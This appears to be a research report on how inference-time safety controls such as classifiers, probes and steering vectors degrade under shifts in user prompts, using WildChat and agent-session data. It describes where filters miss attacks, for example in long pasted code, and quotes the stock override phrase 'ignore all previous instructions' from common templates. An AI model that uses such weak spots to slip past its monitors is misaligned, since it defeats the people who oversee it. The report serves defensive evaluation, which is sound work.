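# Whether inference-time safety controls keep working when users' prompts change

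## The controls, and what it means for prompts to shift

Developers can make a large language model safe during training, which changes the model itself, or while it is running, when they can restrain it without retraining it. Measures of the second kind are called inference-time controls, since inference means running a finished model. A developer can give the model standing instructions, alter its internal computation, interfere with how it chooses each small piece of text, or filter what users send and what they get back.

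Developers rely on these controls partly because training has not been enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Google DeepMind built to guard against the use of its Gemini models for cyberattacks. The paper starts from the premise that current training does not make models reject harmful requests robustly enough.

Before release, a developer tests a control on a collection of prompts, the texts that users send to a model. Even if the control passes, users will then send other prompts, in other proportions, and a few will try to get around it, so the test may not show how well the control will work in use. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) identifies stationarity as the assumption under which safety filters usually run. This is the expectation that future inputs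 will resemble the ones on which the developer calibrated the filter. Whether a departure from this assumption matters depends partly on where in the system each control acts.

### One message through a deployed system

A user might paste a long file of code into a chat assistant and ask it to find a security weakness. The user may own the code and want to fix it, or may want to break in.

The operator's software puts a **system prompt** in front of the user's message, with standing instructions from the developer or the company running the product. According to Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), people now broadly agree that these instructions apply to the whole conversation and override anything in later messages that conflicts with them. Developers use them for content policies, personas and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer its safeguards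 are meant to prevent. Models learn this precedence in training rather than having it programmed in, so they can get it wrong.

The software next cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token the model computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and these numbers are its **activations**. Activation steering acts here. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) writes the usual form as

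h′ = h + λd,

where h is the list of activations at some layer, d is the steering vector (a direction that goes with a behaviour such as refusing, which researchers compute from contrasting examples) and λ sets the strength. In this basic version λd is the same for every prompt. h is not, which is already a reason to expect the result to vary.

Steering has mostly been a research method, but in June 2026 Anthropic listed it among the safeguards for a public model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), the company would make the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models, without telling users. It would use "prompt modification, steering vectors" or a light form of retraining, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it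 would make the safeguard visible, and the revised documentation instead describes switching to a different model.

The model uses the activations to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A **decoding-time method** changes those probabilities before the software picks, for instance by lowering the chances of tokens that would begin a harmful answer. Models learn in training to refuse some requests, and system prompts, steering and decoding-time methods can all make a refusal more or less likely.

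Filters, by contrast, can stop an exchange whatever the model was about to write. A **guard classifier** is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or disallowed. An **activation probe** assigns the same labels using activations, which the main model computes anyway, so it needs very little extra computation. Both produce a score, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold the developer has set.

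*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic chains the two. A probe screens every exchange and sends whatever it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard classifier and takes more computing time. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time but does not interrupt the user. In an earlier version of the chain, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. These classifiers examine the answer together with the prompt, batch by batch as the model writes, so they can still flag an answer that began normally.

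What happens to a flagged request depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the web and phone apps send the request to a less capable model and notify the user. The programming interface, which other companies use to build products, blocks the request by default and gives a reason.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) groups the controls differently. It puts steering and decoding-time methods together, alongside system-prompt strategies and safety classifiers, and adds a group for methods that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first turns each token. Commercial systems layer several kinds of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and detection after the fact, with activation classifiers as a more recent addition. Every layer depends partly on the prompts its developers had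 when they built it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* notes that steering directions come from a fixed calibration set and have to transfer to other prompts. Thresholds also depend on the prompts used to set them. Cunningham and colleagues set several of theirs so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

### Slices, shares and coverage

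A system's **prompt distribution** is the mix of prompts it receives, including how often each kind occurs. **Prompt shift** is any difference between the prompts developers used to build or test a control and the prompts the control is applied to in use. **Natural shift** is prompt shift that arises from ordinary use, without anyone trying to defeat the control. **Adversarial selection** is a deliberate search for prompts on which the control fails.

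To see what a shift does, divide the traffic into **slices**, groups of prompts of one kind whose failure rates the developer measures separately: long conversations, say, or messages in Hindi. If every prompt belongs to exactly one slice, the overall failure rate R is

R = Σ (share of traffic in slice s) × (failure rate in slice s),

with the sum running over all slices. This is bookkeeping and holds exactly. The figures in the following example are invented, and "failure" means that the control handles a prompt wrongly in either direction.

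| Slice (invented figures) | Failure rate | Share in tests | Contribution | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Long conversations | 4% | 8% | 0.32% | 20% | 0.80% |
| Long pasted documents | 30% | 2% | 0.60% | 10% | 3.00% |
| All traffic | | 100% | **1.37%** | 100% | **4.15%** |

The overall rate, R, triples, although the control and its three failure rates have not changed. Pasted documents account for 2.40 of the 2.78 points by which R rises, even though they are still only a tenth of prompts.

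This happened because the control failed more often in some slices than in others, and because users' prompts fell into those slices in different proportions from the test set. If either condition had been absent, the average failure rate would have stayed at 1.37%.

The arithmetic also works only if each slice's failure rate stays fixed, and in real traffic it may change. If users start pasting documents ten times as long, the prompts still fall under "long pasted documents", but the 30% failure rate measured on the old ones may no longer apply. Narrower slices reduce this problem but leave fewer test prompts in each.

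**Coverage** is the share of expected traffic that belongs to kinds of prompts on which the developer has tested the control. Suppose the test set in the example had contained no pasted documents. Coverage of the deployed mix would then be 90%. The tested kinds contribute 1.15 percentage points to the overall rate, and the untested 10% could add anywhere from 0 to 10 points, so the developer could claim only that the overall rate is between 1.15% and 11.15%.

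Real results can be as uneven across slices as those in the invented example. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe without any very long prompts, then tested it on both short and long ones. It missed 9.98% of attacks in short prompts and 87.88% of attacks placed beside whole code repositories. Its summary error was still only 3.53%, because that figure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and the probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. The weights reflect the researchers' priorities rather than shares of traffic, so 3.53% does not predict how often the probe would fail in use.

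Conversation length matters in consumer products too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI has since worked specifically on long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations, which were designed to be difficult, improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. How much these gains lower the overall failure rate depends on how often the safeguards previously failed in such conversations and what share of traffic they make up.

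### Letting harm through and blocking harmless use

A classifier's **false negative rate** is the fraction of harmful items it misses, and its **false positive rate** is the fraction of harmless items it flags. The equivalent of a false positive in a model's own answers is **over-refusal**, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Because the two rates are calculated over different sets of prompts, each needs its own sum over slices, with its own shares.

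A change that reduces harmful responses often increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and vice versa. Anthropic tested Fable 5 in seven languages, first through the API without a system prompt and then as configured for its chat site, claude.ai. The share of harmful requests that received a harmless response was 96.94% through the API and 98.51% in the claude.ai configuration, so about half as many got through. Over-refusal rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. The underlying model was the same in both tests. The system prompt is the obvious explanation, but it isn't proven, because Anthropic also configures its classifiers differently across products. Anthropic says updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed a decline in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, but businesses that use the model without that prompt don't get the fix.

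Prompt shift can make a filter miss more attacks or flag more harmless prompts. Another probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed none of the very long attacks, but it flagged 82.14% of very long harmless prompts, compared with 1.12% of short ones. Anyone who measured only missed attacks would have judged it perfect on long inputs.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept one kind of error to avoid another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users, because it judged that missing a harmful request could be catastrophic. By August 2026 the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might interrupt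 legitimate work, including tasks with no evident link to cybersecurity.

Low averages can also hide this kind of failure. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. A system that flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random would have a rate of 0.05%, but so would one that flagged nothing in 99% of traffic and one exchange in 20 in the remaining 1%, which might come from the chemistry students.

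### The average and the worst case

When a control passes a test, we still don't know how much its performance varies across slices of prompts, whether ordinary use moves towards the slices where it is weak, or whether someone can deliberately find prompts that make it fail.

A developer can study unevenness in a control's effect in the laboratory by testing enough kinds of prompts, but much research has had other priorities. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that work on steering has mainly concerned how to construct the steering signal, leaving open how to evaluate its reliability under deployment conditions. One early exception, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect on each input and found that on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. To learn how users' prompts change in ordinary use,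 a developer needs records of real traffic, because testing on a fixed set of prompts cannot reveal it.

When attackers deliberately search for prompts that defeat a control, the relevant measure is the worst case, meaning the failure rate on the most damaging prompt anyone can find. R is an average, and an attacker has no reason to send average traffic. In the invented example, the control fails 30% of the time for someone who sends only long pasted documents, whatever other users send. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 97% chance of at least one success. A particular wording within that slice may also work every time, so the worst case can be 100% even when R is close to zero.

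This is why Cunningham and colleagues report a search for attacks as well as a flag rate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system, and none found a single method that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That result could not have been calculated from the 0.05% flag rate.

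## How real prompts differ from the prompts used in testing

Natural shift raises a control's failure rate only if users' prompts differ from the test prompts in ways that affect the control. Companies publish few of their users' prompts, so outsiders learn about real prompts mostly from a few public collections, especially WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the original release contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

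### An experiment on shifted prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a method called LENS and conversations from WildChat to study how a model performs on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Seegmiller and Preum kept only the user's first message and the model's reply from each English conversation, which left about 479,000 pairs.

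They divided these pairs by time, user group and place. They cut the collection into 12 equal consecutive parts, which they call months, then trained on everything up to one month and tested on a later one. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent, treating each internet address as one person. They also compared nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. The combinations gave 192 settings, each pairing a set of training prompts with a different set of test prompts.

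Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models on each of the 27 distinct training sets used across the settings, producing 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included prompts from the same month, group or place as the test prompts, but never the test prompts themselves. The oracle represents what a developer could have achieved by knowing in advance what users would send. In each setting, both models answered 100 test prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better or whether they tied.

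To measure how far the prompts had moved, the researchers used several scores, of which MAUVE separated the sets best. MAUVE turns each prompt into a point by averaging the model's activations over its tokens, then groups nearby points into clusters. The share of training prompts in each cluster gives one distribution, P, and the share of test prompts gives another, Q. The method then forms mixtures of the two,

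R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1,

and calculates how much information is lost when R stands in for P and when it stands in for Q. Plotting one loss against the other as λ varies gives a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it, scaled so that identical sets score 1 and sets with almost nothing in common score close to 0.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
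| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random | 0.96 | not tested | | |

Pairs of random samples from the same English prompts score 0.96 on average, so the lower values reflect real differences between the prompts. The mix of English prompts sent to one service changed a good deal within about a year.

Seegmiller and Preum found that the shifted models lost an average of 73% of their comparisons with the oracle. This figure doesn't measure how much worse their answers became. The judge recorded only which answer was better, so a small but consistent disadvantage would also produce a high loss rate. The high average comes from shifts across user groups and places. For shifts over time, the oracle won only about 54% of the comparisons, excluding ties.

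Prompts shifted less across user groups than over time, yet the shifted models lost to the oracle twice as often. The experimental design partly explains this. To test month 5, the oracle might train on months 0 to 5 and the shifted model on months 0 to 2. Half of the oracle's training pool is then shared with the shifted model, and only about a sixth comes from the month being tested, so the two should perform similarly. In contrast, models from different user groups or places had no training prompts in common. MAUVE doesn't measure this overlap because it compares the shifted model's training prompts with the test prompts and ignores the oracle's training prompts.

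This explains the mild results over time, but not win rates of 1% and 2%. Two copies of the same base model, one fine-tuned on prompts from Michigan and the other on prompts from Pennsylvania, would probably answer most questions about equally well, so a judge should prefer each of them fairly often.

Automated prompts may explain some of it. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but kept near-copies, and they found one template from high-volume users several times in a small sample they read by hand. An oracle could therefore have been trained on near-copies of its test prompts. A few senders can also dominate a group. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) cleaned a later, larger release, WildChat-4.8M, and dropped 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks or had sent unusually many conversations. This removed 677,000 of the 3.2 million conversations they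 started with, about a fifth.

Still, templates would have to cover nearly every test prompt to bring the win rate down to 2%, and low-volume users' prompts were too varied for that, so something else in the set-up probably contributes. Training two models on separate samples from the same group would help check this, because each should win about half the time. Seegmiller and Preum report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 87% and 88% is due to shift.

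The distance between training and test prompts only partly predicts how often a model loses comparisons. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell and models lost more comparisons. But a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of its comparisons, while the time-shifted models lost 44%, even though its MAUVE of 0.54 equaled their average.

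MAUVE, a score of how similar two sets of text are, reflects how common each type of prompt is but not how often the control fails on it. If requests for recipes double, the score drops even though a control that handles recipes well is unaffected. But the score barely moves if 1% of users adopt a phrase that disables the control. A distance score can show that traffic has changed, but somebody then has to measure the failures.

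The experiment measured how well small models followed ordinary instructions, using a version of WildChat with toxic conversations removed, so it also provides no direct evidence about safety controls. Its most reliable result for this report is how much the prompts shifted.

### Whose prompts the collections contain

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat's users with about 12,000 people who used Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, in 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat does not represent typical use. This matters for developers who use the dataset to forecast how a model will behave after release.

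Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed their habits very little, and most of the change came from new users who used the product differently. If that holds for other products, a developer should expect prompts to change when a product reaches new people, even if existing users keep the same habits.

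Safety test sets differ from real user traffic. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models. About half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and 26 were made by filling in templates. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 reused older ones at least in part, so the older datasets' gaps carry over. *Intent Laundering* (2026) concludes that attack datasets do not faithfully represent real adversarial behaviour either.

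The prompts used in testing are also short. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports prompt lengths for two widely used sets. The direct harmful requests in HarmBench average 18 tokens, and the longest is 39 tokens. Prompts in WildJailbreak, which wraps harmful requests in jailbreak tactics, average 142 tokens.

### Long conversations

Public collections are also of little use for studying long conversations. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of conversations in WildChat consist of a single message and a single reply, as do over 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations recorded on a website that offered 25 models.

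For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that people had published through the share links of five chatbots. These conversations averaged 4.62 exchanges overall and 5.28 for ChatGPT, compared with 1.61 in WildChat and 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. People may well choose to share their longer and more interesting conversations, so the average across all conversations on these services could be lower.

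OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a new set of long test conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The latest models stayed above 95% reliability. OpenAI cautioned that error rates in such tests do not represent average traffic. It estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include around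 five, which is why it needs special test sets.

By May 2026, OpenAI had extended the work from long conversations to risks that build up over several separate ones. ChatGPT can now keep short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs for a limited time and consult them in later chats. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, OpenAI reports that safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A test that presents each conversation on its own would not detect failures that depend on earlier conversations, or this improvement.

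OpenAI did not report in its August, October and May posts what share of ChatGPT's traffic consists of long conversations, or how often the safeguards fail in ordinary ones. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much the safeguards' weakness in long conversations adds to the overall failure rate.

### Templates and pasted documents

Much of what chatbots receive comes from software rather than from someone typing. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. By that definition, 39% of conversations in WildChat-4.8M are templated, and the ten most common templates account for over 15%. The most common, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a character in a gaming group's chat. Most of the top ten arrived in bursts after September 2024, too late to have affected the LENS experiment. But the second most common,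 a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, had already appeared by then, and Seegmiller and Preum found it among their later prompts.

A random sample from WildChat-4.8M contains so many copies of a few templated prompts that one repeated mistake can dominate the result. To prevent this, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) kept at most five prompts from any group that began with the same 100 characters. This makes the test more varied, but its average no longer reflects the original traffic, which included all the copies.

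Two of the ten most common templates tell the model to "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase familiar from jailbreaks. One then asks for an article about a film, and the other asks whether a text is a job advertisement. Together they account for about 59,000 conversations, or 1.8% of the collection. A filter that treated the phrase as a sign of attack would flag all of them. Anthropic set several classifier thresholds so that 0.1% of WildChat would be flagged. In a sample that included all of these conversations, a classifier that flagged either template could exceed that rate several times over.

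Pasted documents are harder to count, and the best available clue is message length. Yan and colleagues calculate an average of 1,993 tokens per user message in WildChat, with a standard deviation of 8,800, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 135 in their own dataset of shared conversations. A standard deviation more than four times the average means a minority of messages are extremely long. Some of that length must come from templates with long instructions. *Search Arena* (2025) gives a much lower average for WildChat, 595, so the two teams evidently counted differently, but even the lower figure is about ten times the 57 it reports for a chatbot with web search. Code adds to the variety, and *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found model-written code in 18.4% of WildChat conversations.

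### Mixed languages

Röttger and colleagues found that 78.5% of safety datasets were exclusively in English, but in the original WildChat release, 46% of conversations were in English. The share was higher in the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, where English made up 61.8%, Japanese 18%, and 93 other languages the rest.

A translated test set would still leave out people who mix languages. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 WildChat conversations that combined Korean and English. In some, users put words from one language into a sentence in the other. In others, they gave an instruction in one language about a text in the other, such as a request in Korean to edit an English draft. Users specified the language of the answer in only 45 of the conversations.

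Oh and colleagues then built a benchmark from these patterns. When the instruction and the text were in different languages, five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered in the expected language only 58% to 68% of the time. When the prompt named the expected language, they almost always used it. The results show that models competent in two languages can still mishandle prompts that mix them, though the benchmark does not test safety.

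It is unclear how often users mix languages. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) observed 42 multilingual participants and found that between 28% and 67% switched language at least once in a conversation, depending on the chatbot and the topic. Because the study was designed to examine switching and its sample was small, these figures are weak evidence about general traffic.

### Agent transcripts

An AI agent works through a task by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a command, and reading the results. The prompt at each step is therefore a record of the task so far, and a human wrote little of it.

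*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median step, the model had about 119,000 tokens of history, thousands of times the length of a HarmBench request. It received 875 new tokens and wrote 214. User messages started about one step in nine, and tool results started the rest. In nearly 10% of sessions, the history approached the model's limit and the software replaced it with a summary, so the model no longer had the original wording.

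Tool use also makes up much of the traffic in larger collections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Over 45% of the tool calls were commands to the operating system. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions on the software platform GitHub, with an average of 45 tool calls each. All three collections describe programmers, and all but *AgentLogs* rely on volunteers or the researchers' own circle, so agents that book travel or answer customers may produce quite different transcripts.

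Of the real prompts, those in coding-agent sessions differ most from the prompts usually used to test safety controls. The Google DeepMind probe that missed most attacks placed alongside whole code repositories was trained on shorter prompts, and coding agents routinely read that kind of material. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of prompts and tool results from their collection to protect privacy, but the other two collections include prompts and tool calls, so developers can build tests from real agent sessions.

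## Why the effect of activation steering varies from prompt to prompt

The differences between real prompts and test prompts matter for activation steering if the effect of a steering vector varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers have studied this most closely for contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to compute steering vectors.

### Computing a vector and measuring its effect

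The method starts with a set of questions about one behaviour, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each question x has two answers, labelled (A) and (B). One answer, y₊, shows the behaviour and the other, y₋, does not. A researcher runs the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of y₊ and once by the letter of y₋, and records the activations at that letter in one chosen layer, L.

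Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes much of what the two runs have in common and leaves what differs between the answers. Part of that difference is just the letter, so researchers decide at random which answer gets (A), and over many questions the effect of the letter should cancel out. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)],

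where a(x, y) stands for the activations in layer L at the answer letter. To steer the model, the researcher adds λv to the activations in that layer while the model answers a new question. A positive multiplier λ should produce more of the behaviour, and a negative one less.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect by subtracting the logit of the y₋ letter from the logit of the y₊ letter. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A difference of 0 means that the two letters are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means that y₊ gets 88% of the probability they share. They calculated this logit difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. They call the slope **steerability**. A slope of 2 means that raising the multiplier by 1 adds 2 to the logit difference. A negative slope means that the vector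 moves the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

Averages can hide negative slopes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector has a slope of +2 on 60% of inputs and −1 on the other 40%. The average is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.8,

which looks like a vector that works. The slope of a line fitted to the averaged results always equals the average of the individual slopes, so a test that reports only the average cannot tell this vector from one with a slope of +0.8 on every input. The two would behave quite differently. On questions where the model was undecided, a multiplier of 1 would raise the probability of y₊ from 50% to 69% everywhere if all slopes were +0.8. With the mixed slopes, the probability would rise to 88% on most questions and fall to 27% on the rest.

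The mixed vector is also more vulnerable to changes in users' prompts. If inputs with negative slopes grew from 40% to 70% of traffic, the average slope would fall to −0.1, and steering would do slight harm overall.

A reversed slope doesn't always turn a good answer into a bad one. If the logit difference starts at 5 and steering lowers it to 4, the probability of y₊ only falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. The share of inputs with a reversed slope is therefore higher than the share whose answers go from good to bad.

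### Reversals on familiar questions

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most from a collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each behaviour. They used two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat (7 billion parameters) and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat (14 billion). For each dataset, they computed a steering vector on 40% of the questions and tested it on a separate 50%, so the test questions were of the same kind as those used to compute the vector.

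Even without any prompt shift, the slopes varied widely within each dataset, and some were negative. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction for almost half the inputs. Some datasets had two distinct clusters of inputs, one where the vector worked as intended and another where it had the opposite effect.

Some of this variation came from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had randomised the answer letters, many vectors worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter. That letter was (B) in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals and (A) in one about self-awareness. When the options were "Yes" and "No", vectors tended to work better if the intended answer was "Yes".

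The invented slopes of +2 and −1 could arise in this way. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference by encouraging the behaviour, but also adds 1.5 in favour of the letter (A). The slope is then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 when (A) is the intended answer and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 when (B) is. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average slope of 0.5, the correct figure for the behaviour itself, but steering still lowers the logit difference on half of the inputs.

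Format effects of this kind explained much of the variation in some of the datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Chatbot users rarely ask a model to choose between (A) and (B), so this particular bias should matter little in ordinary conversations. But it suggests that a vector can pick up features of its training examples that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and other such features may be harder to notice.

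Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. In two of the four tests, they computed the vectors without these instructions, then applied the vectors to questions that began with an encouraging or discouraging instruction. In the other two, they computed the vectors under a system prompt that pushed one way and applied them to questions in which the user's instruction pushed the other way.

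The vectors often transferred to the changed prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean an identical order). The average effect was weaker than on the original prompts, particularly for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety because developers need steering most where a prompt makes the model behave differently from usual.

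These tests changed only the instructions, so the fairly good transfer may not extend to long documents, mixed languages or agent transcripts.

### Why one direction does not suit every prompt

For a small multiplier, basic calculus gives the change in the logit difference on prompt x as approximately

λ g(x) · v,

where g(x) is the gradient, the direction in activation space that raises the logit difference fastest on that prompt. The product g(x) · v is positive when the two directions are less than 90° apart and negative when they are more than 90° apart. The vector v is the same for every prompt, but g(x) is not, because the layers after L are nonlinear and what they do with a change depends on everything else in the prompt. If those layers were linear, the vector would have the same slope on every prompt with the same two answer tokens.

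The training examples partly indicate how well a single direction can work. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets used in earlier work. For each dataset, they computed steering vectors from seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples or an answer letter at the end. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but they moved 29% to 43% of test inputs in the opposite direction, depending on the prompt type. In individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

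Braun and colleagues then looked at the individual activation differences that are averaged to make each vector. When these pointed in similar directions, the vector had a larger effect overall and had the opposite of its intended effect on fewer inputs. An invented two-dimensional example shows a possible reason. Suppose 60% of training questions give the difference (2, 0) and 40% give (−1, 1). The average, (0.8, 0.4), is about 108° from (−1, 1), so adding it moves the less common kind of question away from the behaviour, even though those questions helped determine the vector.

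*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is a master's thesis by the paper's first author. It uses the same model and datasets as the paper, so its identical 29–43% figure is not an independent replication. To extend the geometric analysis, Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is 1 when the differences all point the same way. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel out in the average, which shortens the vector and raises the ratio. The ratio was about 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

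We can convert these ratios to rough angles by assuming that all the differences have the same length. The average cosine of the angle between the differences and the vector is then 1 divided by the ratio, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to about 60° and a ratio of 4 to about 76°. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would be close to 90° apart, so 60° reflects a real common direction. But even the best vectors leave out much of what separates the two answers to any particular question. On the six datasets that were easiest to steer, 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on the type of training prompt.

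Stronger steering or more training data would not solve this. Raising the multiplier also strengthens the effect on inputs that steering pushes opposite to the intended direction. Most vectors computed from 150 training questions already pointed in nearly the same direction as those computed from 500, so small samples do not explain the disagreement.

Braun and colleagues found that in datasets that were hard to steer, the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped along the steering vector, which makes overlap a related warning sign. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training sets with less separation between the two groups produced vectors that steered worse than vectors from random sets of the same size.

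Developers can calculate agreement and separation from the training examples alone. These measures predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but not which users' prompts will make a steering vector backfire.

Making the differences agree more closely does not necessarily make a vector more reliable either. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, agreement rose, but the resulting vectors worked no better. Perhaps each pair then contained the same contrast between two instructions, so the differences agreed because of the instructions rather than the behaviour. Braun notes that the link between agreement and reliability is a correlation, and that both may result from whether the model represents a behaviour along one consistent direction.

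### From choosing a letter to writing an answer

Tan et al. and Braun et al. tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, all several generations old, and asked them to choose between two short answers. This format makes the effect on each input easy to measure, but it tests only a single token. For instance, a vector might make a model choose the sycophantic option more often without making its written answers more sycophantic.

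In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested both kinds of answer by applying contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. On multiple-choice questions, the vectors shifted the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions Raj used to choose the settings and 12.4 points on new ones. This stable average is consistent with the earlier work, because individual inputs can still move in opposite directions.

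The effect was weaker when the topic changed. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and applied them to political questions, and vice versa. The effect still had the intended sign in 14 of 16 combinations of model and steering direction, but it was statistically clear in only nine. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new topic. A developer who tested a vector on one topic could overestimate its effect on another by about a factor of two.

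For written answers, Raj gave each model 24 prompts per behaviour and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Not steered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. It could reduce refusals but did not increase them, and hallucination rose slightly whether steering was meant to increase or reduce it. With so few prompts, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be chance, and Raj did not check the scores against human ratings. The results still show that steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not have the same effect on written answers.

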